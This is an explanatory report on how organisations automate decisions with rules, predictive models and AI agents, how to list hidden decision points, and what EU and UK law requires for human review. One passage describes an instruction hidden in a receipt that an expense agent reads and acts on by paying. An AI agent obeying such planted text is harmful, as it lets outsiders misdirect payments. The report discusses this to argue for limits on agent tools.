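# Automated decisions by AI in organisational processes and the oversight they need

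## How AI systems come to make decisions inside an organisation

In automated decision-making, software makes decisions that an employee would otherwise make, such as whether to pay a claim, suspend an account, reorder stock or change how a form works, and these decisions take effect without a person having considered the case. Organisations have made decisions this way for decades, mostly with fixed rules. Machine learning and, more recently, AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps and acting through software tools) have made it possible to automate decisions that nobody could write rules for. This makes oversight harder, because someone still has to choose which decisions to hand over and find out when the software gets them wrong.

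### Processes, cases and decision points

A process is a repeatable series of steps that an organisation uses to turn a request or an input into a result. Hiring and restocking a shelf are both processes. Each run through a process is a case, such as one applicant or one order for more stock. Many steps only move the case along. A decision point is a step with several possible outcomes that lead to different next steps. For example, when an employee claims expenses, a program records the receipt, and someone compares it with the travel policy and then approves the claim, rejects it or asks for more information. The last step is the decision point. Recording the receipt isn't one, although a mistake there can still lead to a wrong decision.

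The textbook *Fundamentals of Business Process Management* defines process management as managing "entire chains of events, activities and decisions" rather than improving activities one at a time. The work runs in a loop, and *Process Analytics* (2025) lists the phases most versions share: analysis, redesign, implementation and monitoring. For expense claims, that means describing how claims are handled now, running the process, measuring it (days per claim, cost, mistakes), changing something and measuring again. Managing the whole chain matters for automation because software that approves a claim in one second helps the employee very little if the finance team still makes payments only on the last Friday of the month.

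### Rules, models and agents

An organisation can automate the expense decision in three quite different ways.

The oldest way to automate a decision is a fixed rule, such as "approve any claim under $50 that has a receipt". The same claim always gets the same answer, and anyone can read the rule to see why. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) describes rules as suited to repetitive tasks where designers can anticipate every scenario. When no rule covers a case, the system halts or needs a person's input, which is fairly harmless because somebody notices. It is worse when a rule covers a case that its author didn't foresee. If an employee splits a $90 dinner into two claims of $45, the rule approves both, and this can go on for years without anyone noticing.

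A predictive model works from past cases. After training on several years of claims that auditors accepted or rejected, it estimates the probability that each new claim is improper, say 7%. Someone must set a cut-off to turn that estimate into a decision, for example by paying claims below 10% and rejecting those above it. Lowering the cut-off stops more improper claims but also blocks more valid ones, and no cut-off eliminates both errors unless the model separates the two groups perfectly.

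A model's failures are harder to notice than those of a rule-based system, because a model will usually score a strange claim that might make a rule-based system stop. If the company opens an office in Zurich, where hotels cost far more than anything in the training data, the model may flag every claim from that office. Roy (2026), writing for 451 Research, a technology research group within S&P Global, warns that missing, noisy or biased data makes a model's output unreliable and potentially unfair, and that many decisions need up-to-date data, which is hard to supply. Roy also points to the "black box" problem, in which nobody can reconstruct why the model scored a claim as it did, or defend the decision when it turns out to be wrong.

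An AI agent gets a goal and some tools, and works out the steps itself. For example, it might be told to settle a claim in line with the travel policy, using the mailbox, the calendar and the payment system. On one claim it reads the receipt, checks the calendar for a matching trip, emails the hotel for an itemised bill and pays. It may handle the next claim differently. Dumas and colleagues explain that in a rule-based process, designers model the sequence of steps and the decision points upfront, whereas an agent determines the flow as it goes. As a result, the process diagram no longer shows every decision, such as the one to email the hotel.

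Agents can fail when later steps build on an early mistake. If an agent reads Swiss francs as dollars at the start, the payment will be wrong even if every later step is correct. Small error rates also add up. Suppose a claim takes ten steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a run with no mistakes is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so nearly one run in five contains an error. This rough estimate is probably pessimistic, since agents sometimes catch their own mistakes and not every mistake changes the outcome.

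*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one part of such a system and spreads to others. One of its examples is a poisoned document that leads to an action. In the expenses example, this would happen if somebody hid an instruction in the text of a receipt and the agent read it and paid. A forged receipt can also fool a rule or a model, but the damage is limited to one wrong answer. An agent can do whatever its tools permit, so the limits on those tools matter a great deal.

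Real processes mix the three. Dumas and colleagues separate the question of who performs a step from the question of who directs the whole process. Their example is a detective who keeps control of an investigation, leaves the search of criminal records to rule-based software and gives the analysis of digital evidence to an agent. So the statement "we use an agent for this" means little until one knows which steps the agent performs and who picks the next step. (Theirs is a position paper that sketches how future systems should look. It is good evidence for the vocabulary and no evidence of how well such systems work.)

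### Decisions about a case and decisions about the process

All the decisions so far concerned one claim. Software can also decide to change the product, service or process itself, which affects every later case.

| | Decision about a single case | Decision that changes the thing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Product: a photo-sharing app | Remove one picture | Change the default privacy setting for new accounts |
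| Service: parcel delivery | Refund one customer for a late parcel | Shorten the delivery time that the company promises everyone |
| Internal process: expense claims | Approve one claim | Raise the amount below which a claim needs no receipt |

Dumas and colleagues similarly distinguish operational uses of process data, which recommend or trigger actions in running cases day by day, from tactical uses, which inform managers' decisions about changing the process. With tactical uses, a few weeks to a few months typically pass between the decision and the change. Intended or not, this delay has worked as a safeguard because it gives people time to object. The agentic systems that Dumas and colleagues envisage could remove it, since they define such a system as one that may discover, validate and apply improvements autonomously.

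A mistaken refund costs the delivery company one refund, but a mistaken change to the receipt threshold affects every claim until someone reverses it. Checking claims against the rules will never find that error, because each claim is handled correctly under the new rule. However, an organisation changes its rules far less often than it handles cases, so a person can usually examine each change even where nobody could examine each case.

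### Where the person stands

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which helps establish what a person is there to do. The model's 7% is a prediction. "Reject" is a recommendation as long as someone else makes the choice, and becomes an automated decision when nobody has to consider it first. Execution happens when the money is transferred. A person can hold any of three positions in this process.

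One form of oversight is to have a person approve each of the system's recommendations before anything happens, an arrangement often called a "human in the loop". This is slow, and it limits the organisation to as many cases as its staff can read. It also depends on the person weighing each case. Someone who approves 400 claims in a morning has probably weighed none of them, in which case the decisions are in effect automated. Reviewers easily fall into this habit because checking a system that is usually right seldom turns up an error.

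A supervisor can also follow decisions as they take effect automatically and stop the bad ones. Dumas and colleagues give people this role in autonomous processes, where they intervene only to prevent undesired consequences. This works only if there is time to intervene before a decision has its effect, or if someone can undo the effect. For example, a supervisor can cancel a stock order an hour after the system places it if the supplier doesn't ship until the evening, but can't recall a text message already sent to 50,000 phones.

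In the most distant position, a manager sets the goal and the limits in advance and afterwards reviews totals, such as how many claims the system approved, what they cost and how many employees complained. This works at any volume, but it will miss errors that cancel out in the totals or that fall on a small group of people. For example, the approval rate can hold steady at 94% even if the system wrongly approves some claims and wrongly rejects the same number of others.

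Decisions are still automated when people only watch them being made or review the totals. If a person genuinely approves each decision, it is no longer automated, though the law has its own definitions. A company can use different arrangements for different decisions. For example, it can let software approve small expense claims, have a manager read the monthly totals, and require that manager's approval before any person or software changes the threshold for a small claim.

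### How common automated decisions are

Most of the 2026 figures come from four surveys, and none of the figures is a count of decisions. Roy reported on a survey by 451 Research. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks US employees. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports a recent result cited by Goldman Sachs. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey.

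| Survey | Who answered | The question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 451 Research, in Roy | Organisations | Do you use AI for decision optimization, and does it run with minimal or no routine human involvement? | 46% use it; 22% have a fully automated deployment |
| Gallup, August | US employees | How often do you use AI in your role? Has your organisation integrated AI tools? | 53% at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, 16% daily; 49% say their organisation has |
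| Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg | US businesses | Did this business use AI in any business function in the last two weeks? | 25.0% |
| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels of organisations | Does your organisation regularly use AI in at least one function? How far has it got with agents? | 89% regular use; 40% of large and 22% of smaller organisations are scaling agents |

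Only 451 Research asked about decisions. Nearly half of the organisations use AI for decision optimization, meaning software that works out the best choice given an objective, such as profit, and constraints, such as a budget. But Roy writes that in the most common arrangement, AI only informs decisions and workflows. Roy also reports that 36% of enterprises automate financial transactions from end to end, which is hard to reconcile with the 22% if both are shares of all organisations. The 36% may describe a smaller group, such as those already using decision optimization, or the two questions may have counted different things. The 22% is the safer number to quote. Only 17% of enterprises fully trust their own AI's predictions, down from a quarter in 2023.

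The other surveys asked about use, and most uses of AI don't involve making decisions. The Census Bureau added detailed questions to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to augment tasks, meaning to help with work that people still do. The leading uses of generative AI were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and document analysis (47%). A firm that only uses a chatbot to tidy up emails can truthfully answer yes to the Census question, even though AI makes none of its decisions. A tool that scores loan applications also counts as augmentation, but it is in effect making the decisions if the loan officer accepts every score.

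The adoption figures depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". When it switched to "any of its business functions", measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The 25.0% figure is very likely based on the new wording, and it's unclear whether the change of name affected the answers.

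Adoption rates also depend on the survey and on how firms are weighted. Early in the year, 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, according to the working paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Rates can fall almost anywhere between 18% and 89% depending on what is asked, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the question.

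McKinsey's figures for agents seem to be a better measure of automated decisions, because its definition requires a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function. Even an agent that meets this definition can carry out several steps alone and then stop for approval before the last, which may be the only one that matters. For example, a coding agent writes a change to the software, and an engineer decides whether to accept it.

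The best estimate, which rests on a single survey, is that about one organisation in five lets AI make at least some decisions without routine human involvement. Automated decisions as a whole must be more common. A system that approves claims under $50 by a fixed rule makes automated decisions, but its owner could reasonably answer in all four surveys that it involves no AI.

### A retailer's warranty claims

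A hypothetical retailer handles 10,000 warranty claims a month. The process starts when a customer reports a faulty product and ends when the retailer pays or refuses the claim. Each claim is a case, and the choice between paying and refusing is the decision point. For each claim, an AI system recommends paying or refusing and estimates how likely its recommendation is to be wrong. So far the system only predicts and recommends. The retailer still has to choose which recommendations, if any, take effect without an employee reviewing them.

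## Listing the decisions a process contains

Before the retailer lets software decide anything, it needs a list of every decision point in its warranty process, including those that nobody there thinks of as decisions. Employees can describe the process, written policies contain some of the rules, and the company's software keeps records of past claims. Each source leaves something out, so the retailer should use all three.

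### Drawing the process

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is the standard way to draw a process. A circle stands for an event, such as the arrival of a claim. A rectangle stands for a task, and a diamond, called a gateway, stands for a place where paths split or join. Arrows show the order, and lanes show which person or department does each task. BPMN has many other symbols, but *tok* (Deja, 2026), a paper on a plain-text version of the notation, cites earlier research in which a few core symbols made up most of what people drew.

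The search for decisions starts with the gateways, the diamonds in the process diagram, though some of them involve no decision. An exclusive gateway sends a case down exactly one path, such as paying or refusing, and an inclusive gateway sends it down one or more. A parallel gateway starts all its paths at once, so no choice is made. An event-based gateway waits and follows the path of whichever event happens first, such as a reply from the customer or the end of a 14-day limit.

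The choice happens in the task before the diamond, and the diamond only routes the case according to the result. So for every diamond, the retailer should ask who does the task before it and what information they have.

The retailer's first drawing might contain a single diamond, between paying and refusing, and one rectangle labelled "check claim" that covers several other decisions. Someone can find these by going through a few real claims with the employee who handles them. The employee first judges whether the claim contains enough information and, if it doesn't, asks for a photo. Only some products go to a workshop for inspection. A customer whose claim succeeds gets either a refund or a replacement.

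### Writing the rules as a table

A BPMN diagram shows that the retailer pays or refuses a claim, but usually not why. A companion standard, Decision Model and Notation (DMN), covers the reasons, so that the retailer can change a rule without redrawing the process. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body, publishes both. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) describes a requirements diagram, which shows related decisions and the knowledge and data each one needs, and a language for writing out the logic, which includes decision tables. *Semantic DMN* (2018) explains that, under the standard, each task that involves a decision gets its own requirements diagram.

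For the warranty claim, the diagram has "pay or refuse" at the top, with arrows leading to it from the purchase date, the price and the cause of the fault. The sales system stores the date and the price, but somebody has to judge from the photos whether the product was defective or the customer broke it. Determining the cause is therefore a separate decision with its own inputs. If an AI system judges the photos and an employee then applies the table, the employee has very little left to decide.

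A decision table has a column for each input, a column for the outcome and a row for each rule. The retailer's first attempt might look like this:

| Rule | Months since purchase | Cause of the fault | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–24 | Defect | Any | Pay |
| 2 | 0–24 | Damage by the customer | Any | Refuse |
| 3 | Over 24 | Any | Any | Refuse |
| 4 | Any | Any | Under $30 | Pay |

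Rule 4 exists because arguing over a cheap product costs more than the product. No rule in the table covers a $200 product bought a year ago if the photos leave the cause unclear. Rules 3 and 4 also conflict. If a $20 kettle fails after 30 months, the claim fails under rule 3 because the warranty has run out, but qualifies for payment under rule 4 because the kettle was cheap.

DMN deals with overlaps through a "hit policy", which the author of the table chooses. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2018), in *Semantics, Analysis and Simplification of DMN Decision Tables*, define four policies for tables that return a single rule's outcome:

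| Hit policy | When several rules match | Result for the $20 kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (the default) | Not allowed | The table is invalid |
| Any | Allowed if the rules agree on the outcome | The table is invalid |
| Priority | The outcome with the highest rank wins | Pay, if the retailer ranks paying above refusing |
| First | The rule nearest the top wins | Refuse |

"First" resolves every conflict between rules, but Red Hat, a software company, notes in its issue tracker that such tables aren't good practice because their meaning depends on the order of the rules. If someone tidying the warranty table moves rule 4 to the top, the retailer starts paying for old kettles.

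"Unique" is the better choice here because it forces the retailer to settle the question. One solution is to limit rule 4 to claims within 24 months whose cause is unclear, and to add a fifth rule that sends such claims to an employee for inspection if the product cost $30 or more. Each claim then matches exactly one rule. The retailer might prefer to pay for all cheap products instead, but it should choose that policy deliberately. Until now, each employee has probably decided for themselves how to handle old kettles.

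Two ranges of months, three causes and two price bands give the table only 12 combinations, which a person can check by hand. Larger tables need software. Calvanese and colleagues treat each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per input. Two rules overlap where their boxes intersect, and a gap is any region that no box covers. It's worth confirming that a DMN editor checks for gaps, because version 1.1 of the standard dropped the setting that declared a table complete. A table without gaps or conflicts can still contain bad rules.

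### Reconstructing decisions from event logs

Diagrams and tables record what people believe happens. An event log records what the software registered. Each row is one event, with at least a case number, an activity and a time, and often also the person responsible and details such as the price. Here is part of a log for two claims:

| Claim | Activity | Time | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Register claim | 3 March, 09:12 | Web form |
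| 1041 | Assess claim | 3 March, 14:40 | Employee 7 |
| 1041 | Pay claim | 3 March, 14:52 | Employee 7 |
| 1042 | Register claim | 3 March, 09:30 | Web form |
| 1042 | Ask for photo | 4 March, 10:05 | Employee 3 |
| 1042 | Close claim | 18 March, 23:59 | System |

Process mining is the analysis of such logs, and Dumas and colleagues list several techniques for it. Process discovery builds a diagram from the sequences in the log, which can show paths that nobody mentioned in an interview. Conformance checking compares the log with the official diagram and might show that employees pay some claims without assessing them. Variant analysis compares groups of cases, such as claims from two regions.

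Techniques that reconstruct a process model from event logs find the points where a process branches, but generally not the reasons for taking one branch over another. Deja simulated 47 event logs and used a standard algorithm to reconstruct a model from each. In 46 of the models, an automatic checker warned about branches with no label or condition, because models reconstructed this way don't include them.

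Analysts use decision mining to look for the conditions that determine which branch a case takes at a fork. For each fork, they collect every past case that reached it, along with the data available at that moment and the branch the case took. An algorithm then searches for the input and cut-off that best separate the branches, and repeats the search within each resulting group. Calvanese and colleagues mention that researchers have used classification methods of this kind to extract DMN tables from event logs.

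Suppose the retailer analyses 1,000 old claims, of which employees refused 200. The best first split is at a product age of 24 months. Employees refused 95 of the 100 claims for older products and 105 of the other 900. Among those 900, the best split is at a price of $500. Employees refused 84 of the 120 claims for products above that price (70%), but only 21 of the other 780 (about 3%). The inferred rule is "refuse if the product is older than 24 months or cost more than $500". The age limit is in the warranty terms, but nobody wrote down the price limit.

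This doesn't prove that employees refuse claims because the product is expensive. Perhaps most of the expensive products are phones, customers drop phones, and the log doesn't record the cause of the fault. In *AUTOBIZ*, a report on a research seminar, De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues give a similar warning about sequences. In their mortgage example, the lender accepts an application, informs the customer and archives the file. The log may show that the lender archived the file right after informing the customer, although neither step causes the other.

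A rule inferred from past decisions describes what employees did, including their mistakes and prejudices, so the analyst should ask them why they decided as they did. The analyst must also leave out data recorded after the decision. Otherwise the algorithm will infer that a retailer pays claims that have a refund amount, which is accurate but useless because the amount is entered only after the claim is approved.

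### Having a language model draft the diagram or the rules

Language models can draft BPMN diagrams from written descriptions, but recent studies suggest that they capture tasks better than decisions. In *A Multi-Layered AI Pipeline for BPMN Generation from Natural Language*, Rancea, Anghel and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with other software and tested the system on an expert description of how heart patients in Romania move between home and hospital. The system found 21 of the 22 tasks but only six of the nine gateways. Rancea and colleagues consider the differences mostly structural, and the diagram may well be good enough to explain the process to a newcomer, but missing a third of the gateways is a serious failure for someone listing decisions. This was only one process, and the same system found seven of eight gateways in a simpler example about dispatching goods.

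Language models can now produce valid process files, but they often get the order of the steps wrong. Deja gave four models a one-page guide to BPMN and 87 process descriptions, and allowed up to four attempts with error messages from a checker. Every model produced a valid file for every description. But when Deja compared the order of the steps with reference versions, average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and missing or invented links lower the score.

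Those scores look worse than they are, because two competent people can draw the same process differently. In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced consultants to model nine descriptions. On a different measure of how well a diagram matched the reference in meaning, the consultants scored 0.52 and the best language model scored 0.50. The consultants were more consistent, while some language models produced very different diagrams from the same text. Lauer and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

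Automatic checkers help less with decisions than their overall results suggest. Deja planted 1,411 faults in process models, and the checker flagged 98% of them. But it flagged only 15 of the 27 exclusive gateways that had no conditions on their branches. A diagram can therefore pass the check while containing a decision with no rule.

Extracting the rules themselves seems to be harder still. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, used 95 DMN models from a Dutch government website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. A language model had to write the rules from the legal text. In the most favourable set-ups, it also received the list of inputs and possible outcomes. Graus could run 58 of the resulting models on every combination of inputs, and on average they agreed with the official model in only 51–53% of the combinations. The test was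 strict in some ways, since rare combinations counted as much as common ones. It also used GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, and current models would probably do better.

The errors were hard to see in the diagrams. One generated model, about wind turbine noise, had a diagram that closely resembled the official one, with a similarity score of 0.85, but the model gave the same answer in only 30% of the combinations. A model about alarm systems looked quite different from the official version and was right every time. An expert who only looks over the diagram could easily approve the wind turbine model and reject the alarm model. It is safer to run the drafted rules on past cases and examine every disagreement. Listing the inputs and outcomes first also helps, as it made the generated models 37–54% more similar in structure to the official ones.

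### Decisions that nobody has recorded

All of these methods depend on somebody having described or recorded the decision. The log has no record of a claim that never enters the system, and a process diagram doesn't mark a step as a decision if nobody regards it as one.

Suppose that the retailer puts a chatbot on its website to help customers fill in the claim form. If a customer mentions water, the chatbot replies that the warranty doesn't cover water damage, and many of these customers give up. The chatbot is then deciding claims, always against the customer, although the retailer considers it an assistant because employees decide every claim that is submitted. If 12,000 people start a claim each month and 10,000 submit one, as many as 2,000 claims end in the chat. If a tenth of those are valid, the chatbot turns away as many as 200 valid claims a month, and none of them appears in the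 retailer's refusal figures.

Ranking can have the same effect. If software ranks 300 job applications and the recruiter reads only the top 40, the software has rejected the other 260 applicants. The order of a queue can also mean that some people may never get an answer, even though everyone's turn should come eventually. If 500 claims arrive each working day, employees can handle 480, and the software always puts the most promising claims first, 20 claims a day stay at the bottom. After 20 working days, 400 customers are waiting.

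Defaults are choices that someone made in advance. If the claim form has "repair" already selected, many customers who would rather have a refund will leave it that way. The AI system needs a default too, for when it is out of service or returns no answer. The software might then pay the claim, refuse it or hold it for an employee, and a programmer may well have picked one of these without asking anybody.

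Time limits can amount to refusals. In the log above, claim 1042 closed automatically at the end of 18 March, 14 days after an employee asked for a photo. The customer got nothing, as if the retailer had refused, but the log contains no refusal. A cap on attempts can have the same effect. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a fictional retailer that makes at most three proposals in response to a customer's request, so a customer who turns down the third gets no order.

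The retailer can find such decisions by counting the cases that enter and leave each step and accounting for every one that disappears. If it is still unsure about a step, it can ask whether a different result there would have changed what someone received or when they received it. If so, the step belongs on the list.

### The decision register

The list can be a simple spreadsheet, or decision register, with one row for each decision point. The table below shows two rows as columns for readability. The seller's account in the table is on an online marketplace, and its details are invented.

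| Field | Refusing a warranty claim | Suspending a seller's account |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The customer gets no refund or replacement | The seller can't list or sell products |
| People affected | The customer | The seller, its staff, and buyers with open orders |
| Volume | 10,000 claims a month to pay or refuse | About 40 suspensions a month |
| Inputs | Purchase date, price, photos, cause of the fault | Complaints, late deliveries, refund rate, fraud alerts |
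| Cost of acting wrongly | The customer pays for a repair that the warranty covers; the retailer may lose the customer | The seller loses its income for as long as the suspension lasts |
| Cost of wrongly not acting | The retailer pays for a product that it didn't owe | Buyers pay for goods that never arrive, and the marketplace refunds them |
| Can it be undone? | Mostly; the retailer can pay later, but the customer may already have bought a new product | Partly; the marketplace can restore the account but not the lost sales |
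| When the truth becomes known | Within days if the workshop inspects the product; otherwise perhaps never | Weeks later, on appeal; for accounts left open, when orders arrive or don't |
| Who decides now | A claims employee, who sees the AI system's recommendation | A fraud analyst on weekdays; at weekends, a rule that suspends any account with five complaints in a day |

The register lists the two kinds of error separately because they usually harm different people. The outcome and the people affected also help determine whether the law treats a decision as significant. Volume matters because an employee can study 40 suspensions a month but not 10,000 claims.

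An organisation can easily be too optimistic when it fills in the field for when the truth becomes known. A retailer that uses photos to refuse a claim never sees the product, so it learns of a mistake only if the customer complains. A suspended seller cannot show that it would have delivered its orders. In both cases the organisation hears about only some of its errors, so a low number of known errors may just mean that few people appealed.

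Hidden decisions need their own rows, including the chatbot's replies about water damage and the closure of claims after 14 days. For the closures, the correct entry under "who decides now" might be a timer that a contractor set up years ago.

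## When the law requires a person to decide or review

The decision register already contains most of what a lawyer will ask about. For each row, the organisation should establish whether the decision is about a person, whether it affects that person significantly, and whether someone really weighs the case before the decision takes effect. The answers determine what the organisation owes the person, from nothing to a human decision in every case. Taking the questions in that order saves work because most rows need no further questions after the first or second.

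### Which decisions the rules cover

Most decisions about products, stock and workflows aren't about a person. A shop that lets software reorder kettles, move a button in its app or send invoices to a different team can generally ignore the laws in this section. A shorter delivery promise affects every customer without singling anyone out. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes routine scheduling, customer service triage and workflow management, unless they materially influence someone's access to things such as a job, a loan or health care.

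Software can cross the line when someone puts its output to a new use. A program that predicts how many parcels will arrive on Monday decides nothing about anyone. If a warehouse uses the same forecast to cut a particular employee's shifts, it does. Similarly, one example in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is a factory where an algorithm predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is the UK's data protection regulator.)

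The ICO suggests judging whether an effect is significant by looking at the person's finances, work, health, education, housing, reputation and access to essential services. Automatically refusing an online credit application counts as significant, and freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can, but recommending a film normally doesn't. The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another, and an organisation that can't reliably tell who would be seriously affected should protect all of them.

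### The general rule in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Courts and regulators read this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

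The "necessary" test is hard to meet. The retailer would struggle to argue that only software can decide its warranty claims, because its employees decide all 10,000 a month today. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the test, so that automating a decision could count as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it.

That proposal is separate from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which changed the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The regulation's full title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the three laws it amends, and the GDPR isn't one of them. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on the change to Article 22. An organisation should check whether they have before relying on the looser test.

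Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice matter a lot in practice. The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving such a score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

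So an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by placing an employee between the score and the customer. If the retailer buys its photo assessments from a software company, and its employees refuse nearly every claim that the software marks as customer damage, the software company may be making automated decisions. The Court didn't set a percentage for "strongly". A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that employees rely strongly on the score, since employees who judge each claim for themselves will also agree with a score that is usually right.

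The other judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerns explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The company can't just hand over a formula, because few people could understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. The retailer might write, for example, that it refused the claim because the software took a crack in the photo for impact damage, and that it would have paid without the crack.

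A company that considers the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. This is a good reason to ask a supplier, before signing a contract, what it can explain about a single result.

### The Uber fine

The largest known penalty under Article 22 is a fine of €824,990,000 that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, took the complaints to the CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters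 is in the Netherlands.

Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, leaving them unable to earn through Uber. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, these included drivers who seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. The software also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low.

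The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had also breached Article 13 of the GDPR by not telling drivers enough about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the first finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board says Uber has since stopped the violations. The same French complaint had already led to two fines for Uber, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

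Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person always reviewed such a case before the suspension became permanent. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings. It considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

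That last figure leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and covers only one of the years in question. The fine is so large partly because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. European courts have often cut or reversed big fines of this kind after years of appeals, so the reasoning is a more reliable guide than the amount. That reasoning matters to anyone who suspends accounts. The regulator treated even a temporary suspension as significant, because the income stops at once. It also evidently didn't accept that a chance to complain afterwards makes up for having no person involved beforehand.

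### High-risk AI systems and platform workers

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, evaluates workers, scores people's creditworthiness, prices life or health insurance, or decides who gets public benefits. Unlike the rules in Article 22, these duties don't depend on whether a person makes the final decision, so a system that only advises a recruiter can also be high-risk.

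Article 14 is mainly about design. The supplier, the company that builds the system, must make it possible for the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Those people should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

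Neither article requires a person to approve every case. A bank could comply with both and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR by letting the system reject loan applications on its own.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against treating the postponement as a broad pause. The GDPR still applies and covers many of the same decisions.

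The Platform Work Directive goes further than either law for people who find work through an app, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, even if the worker has consented to automated decisions or they are necessary for the contract. The platform must also have enough trained staff who can override its systems, and protect them from punishment for doing so. It must assess the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years. Article 11 entitles workers to a written statement of reasons by the day the suspension starts. If a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

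EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive works through those national laws, so a platform has to check the law in each country where it operates. Most of the conduct in the Uber case would be plainly unlawful under Article 10, with no need to settle what "solely automated" means.

### The United Kingdom

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22, which it had shared with the EU, with the more permissive Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now automate significant decisions in most cases if it tells people about them and lets them comment, get a person to intervene and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For decisions using this data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or a legal basis. An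 organisation also can't justify an automated decision by relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for using data.

A decision is solely automated under the new articles if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point where this can still change the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
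- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

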